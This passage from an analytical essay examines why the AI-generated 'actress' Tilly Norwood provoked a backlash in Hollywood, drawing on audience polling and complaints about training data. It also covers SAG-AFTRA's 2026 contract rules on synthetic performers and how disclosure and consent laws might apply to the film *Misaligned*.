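This isn't decisive, because most of the public probably doesn't know how either kind of tool was trained. The published questions also didn't cover people's reasons. An actor who follows the lawsuits might well object to the explosion too.

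Another YouGov survey, of 2,035 people in Britain in late October 2025, did ask why people were concerned, though about AI in streaming generally. Job displacement worried 62 per cent and ethical implications 50 per cent. Ethical implications would include taking performers' work without consent, but also several other things, so it is hard to say how many people had training in mind.

Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* reviews this kind of polling and proposes that people resist AI most in the parts of a film they relate to, such as acting and writing, and where a human contributes least. That fits both the table and what studios have been doing. AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more and more openly. According to TheWrap, Netflix is spending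 up to $600 million on InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, whose AI tools change lighting and backgrounds after filming. These tools also needed training data, though perhaps from different sources than Veo's.

Some viewers object to even small uses of generative AI in films. The horror film *Late Night With the Devil* included a few AI-generated graphics for a fictional talk show, and Stat Significant quotes a graphic designer who marked it down because "We cannot let this become the norm." *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar reaction to an animated segment in Eli Roth's *Ice Cream Man*. A 22-year-old viewer spotted it in the cinema and found it "really off-putting", and people attacked Roth on social media after he admitted using generative AI. Neither case involved an AI actress. Part of the hostility to Tilly may be hostility to generative AI in general,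 which people would have directed at something else if van der Velden had not created her.

### The word "actress"

Calling Tilly an actor itself caused offence. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), the union's president, Sean Astin, objected that Tilly "is not an actual human performer". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025) opens with Tilly looking for an agent, "Like thousands of actors". Van der Velden seems to have seen the problem quickly. In her Instagram reply, she called Tilly "a piece of art" and asked people to judge AI characters as a genre of their own.

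An agent's job is to find work for clients, so an actor could reasonably see an agency that signed Tilly as working for a competitor. Stat Significant doubts that any credible agency would have alienated its human clients by signing Tilly. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* called the Zurich presentation little more than a publicity stunt. If both are right, actors were reacting to a signing that was never likely to happen.

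In 2020 the agency CAA signed Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer who also looks like a young woman, and Hollywood hardly objected. So the idea of an agency representing a digital character isn't enough to explain the anger at Tilly Norwood. But Lil Miquela's makers presented her as an influencer and singer, not as the next Scarlett Johansson. They made her with conventional computer graphics, which don't depend on a model trained on other people's performances. The signing also came before the 2023 actors' strike, in which AI was a central issue. The comparison fits equally well whether people objected to the word "actress" or to the training.

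### A young woman who can't refuse

The actor Chelsea Edmundson wasn't surprised that the first major AI actor was "a young woman that they can fully control". Sophie Maddocks, who studies image-based abuse, made the same objection in more detail for the Annenberg School. She pointed out that Particle6 described Tilly as "always ready to perform", and quoted a joke from the promotional video that the AI had struggled only with consent in romantic scenes, so "we just ignored that". Hume added that real actors can set boundaries, with agents and intimacy coordinators to back them up.

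This objection does not depend on training data. Even if Particle6 paid any performers whose work was used to train the model, it could still make Tilly do whatever it wanted.

It is harder to tell how many people share it. In YouGov's American survey, 70 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men rejected an AI character in a human role. Going by the survey's overall margin of error, that 10-point gap could be about 8 points larger or smaller. Women were also 10 points more likely to reject a film made entirely without human actors or writers, which doesn't call to mind any particular young woman. YouGov didn't ask about Tilly or specify the character's sex either, so women's greater opposition may be to AI replacing people. Launching a male AI actor in the same way would be a better test, and Xicoia planned enough characters to try it.

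### Whether better acting would help

Reviewers panned the 2025 sketch, and many people find AI performers unconvincing. YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,012 British adults about advertising on 6 and 7 July 2026, starting on the day Particle6 announced *Misaligned*. Among those who had seen AI-generated actors in online advertisements, 76 per cent disliked them and 68 per cent found them less convincing than human actors. In the NRG survey that TheWrap reported in March 2026, only 7 per cent thought AI actors were already as good as human ones.

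But bad acting normally gets a bad review and is then forgotten. Blunt's "we're screwed" suggests she thinks the technology might work. Hume cites studies across several art forms in which people preferred identical works when told that a human had made them. If the same is true of acting, a perfect performance from Tilly would still put people off once they knew it was AI-generated.

In its statement, the union says both that audiences "aren't interested" in computer-generated content and that Tilly will put actors out of work. These claims are somewhat at odds, because producers have little reason to cast her if nobody wants to watch her. They could both be true if AI actors first take the parts that audiences barely notice. In the July 2026 survey, 44 per cent found AI actors acceptable as background characters, while in the American survey only 41 per cent thought they could spot an AI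 character in a live-action film.

So far, younger Americans seem to care more about whether an actor is real, although Hume had suggested that a generation raised on streaming might care less. Among Americans under 30, 76 per cent rejected an AI character in a human role, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. The under-30s were also the most confident of spotting one (61 per cent).

Better tools don't seem to be reducing the backlash either. In October 2026 the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg said that AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier, and announced a studio to make films with AI. TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*, which reports both, says audiences were turning against AI films at the same time. Dislike of the results probably made the mockery of Tilly worse, but it's a poor explanation for the union's response.

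### The 2026 contract and the "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA's contract with the studios already required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer, as the union reminded them in September 2025. Talks on a new contract began on 9 February 2026 and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) from the AMPTP, the alliance that bargains for the studios.

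The union's best-known idea was the "Tilly tax", a fee meant to make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, on the need to "make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans". Under the version described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a producer would have paid into a fund the amount a union member would have earned for the role.

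At minimum rates, a fee equal to the actor's pay would not have been much of a deterrent. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) lists a weekly minimum of $2,896 for low-budget films, so six weeks' work would cost $17,376, or about $21,200 with pension and health contributions. A lead actor can often negotiate far more. But van der Velden told Priestley that AI also avoids flights, catering and generators on set, and the fee wouldn't have reduced those savings.

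The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a non-starter because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union accepted other terms, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out:

- Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances".
- They don't intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.
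- They must show this value in comparison with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid.
- They must follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining.
- If they break these terms, the union can seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

TheWrap found that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland expects a dispute to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". It may deter a cautious studio, but it leaves an arbitrator to decide what the clause means.

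Members ratified the contract on 4 June with 91.42 per cent in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton's *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) puts turnout at about 19 per cent, so roughly 17 per cent of eligible members voted for it. The contract runs until 30 June 2030.

The contract does much less about training. If a studio sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available AI system on union members' performances, it must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal, including payment "if any". The actors get no veto and no guaranteed share. The clause also doesn't cover developers who take footage without a licence, as the union alleges the developers of Tilly's tools did.

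The rules on synthetics apply whatever the model learned from. Even a Tilly made only with licensed performances, by people who published every contract, would have to bring "significant additional value" before a studio could use her in place of an actor. The union's statement also says it is "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics", with no exception for those whose makers paid for the data. It would be unfair to conclude from this that the union cares little about training, because it was bargaining with film studios, not with Google or ByteDance.

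Training therefore seems to be a real grievance that only partly explains the backlash. It was the source of the word "stolen", and it gave actors a complaint about what had already been done to them as well as a fear about the future. The threat to jobs explains more of what the union did, and talk of agents representing an AI actress made that threat easy to picture. Without the training issue, there would probably still have been a backlash, though perhaps a milder one.

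### What the rules would require of *Misaligned*

The new contract binds producers who have signed it, and there is no public sign that Particle6 has. The studio might have to sign if it wants well-known American actors to play the human roles, because SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One forbids members from working anywhere for a producer without a union agreement.

Even then, Tilly might not count as a "Synthetic". The contract's definition covers a character made with generative AI for a role in which the producer has hired no human performer. The character must give the clear impression of being a human performer, without being recognisable as a particular one, and must not be "voiced by a natural person". If van der Velden plays Tilly through performance capture, the studio could argue that it has hired a human performer. If she or another actor supplies the voice, Tilly falls outside the definition.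 A Tilly generated entirely from prompts, with an artificial voice, would probably fall within it.

*Misaligned* would then have a better reason than most films to use a synthetic performer, because Tilly plays an AI. Crabtree-Ireland included the case where "the character is itself synthetic" in his list of reasons a producer might give for using one. The union could still reply that a human actor, or a consenting actor's digital replica, could also play an AI.

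New disclosure laws would require little more. New York now requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but it exempts advertisements for films if they use the performer in the same way as the film does. A trailer showing Tilly as she appears in *Misaligned* should therefore need no label. The European Union's AI Act has rules on labelling deepfakes, which were due to apply from August 2026. They cover realistic AI content that resembles existing people, places or events, which may not include an invented woman. For an obviously fictional work, the Act requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the credits might be enough.

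In the July 2026 survey, 94 per cent of British adults said companies should disclose AI-generated actors in advertisements. Such a label would be almost pointless for *Misaligned*, though, because Particle6 is promoting the film as having an artificial star.

Consent laws mostly protect people from copies of themselves. Crabtree-Ireland has urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give Americans ownership of their voice and likeness. It was still a bill when Swezey wrote in March 2026. Under the act, Particle6 would need permission to put a digital twin of a real actor opposite Tilly, but it wouldn't need permission for Tilly herself unless someone such as Briony Monroe could show that Tilly was a replica of them. The bill would do nothing for a performer whose work helped to train the video model but who can't be recognised in the film.
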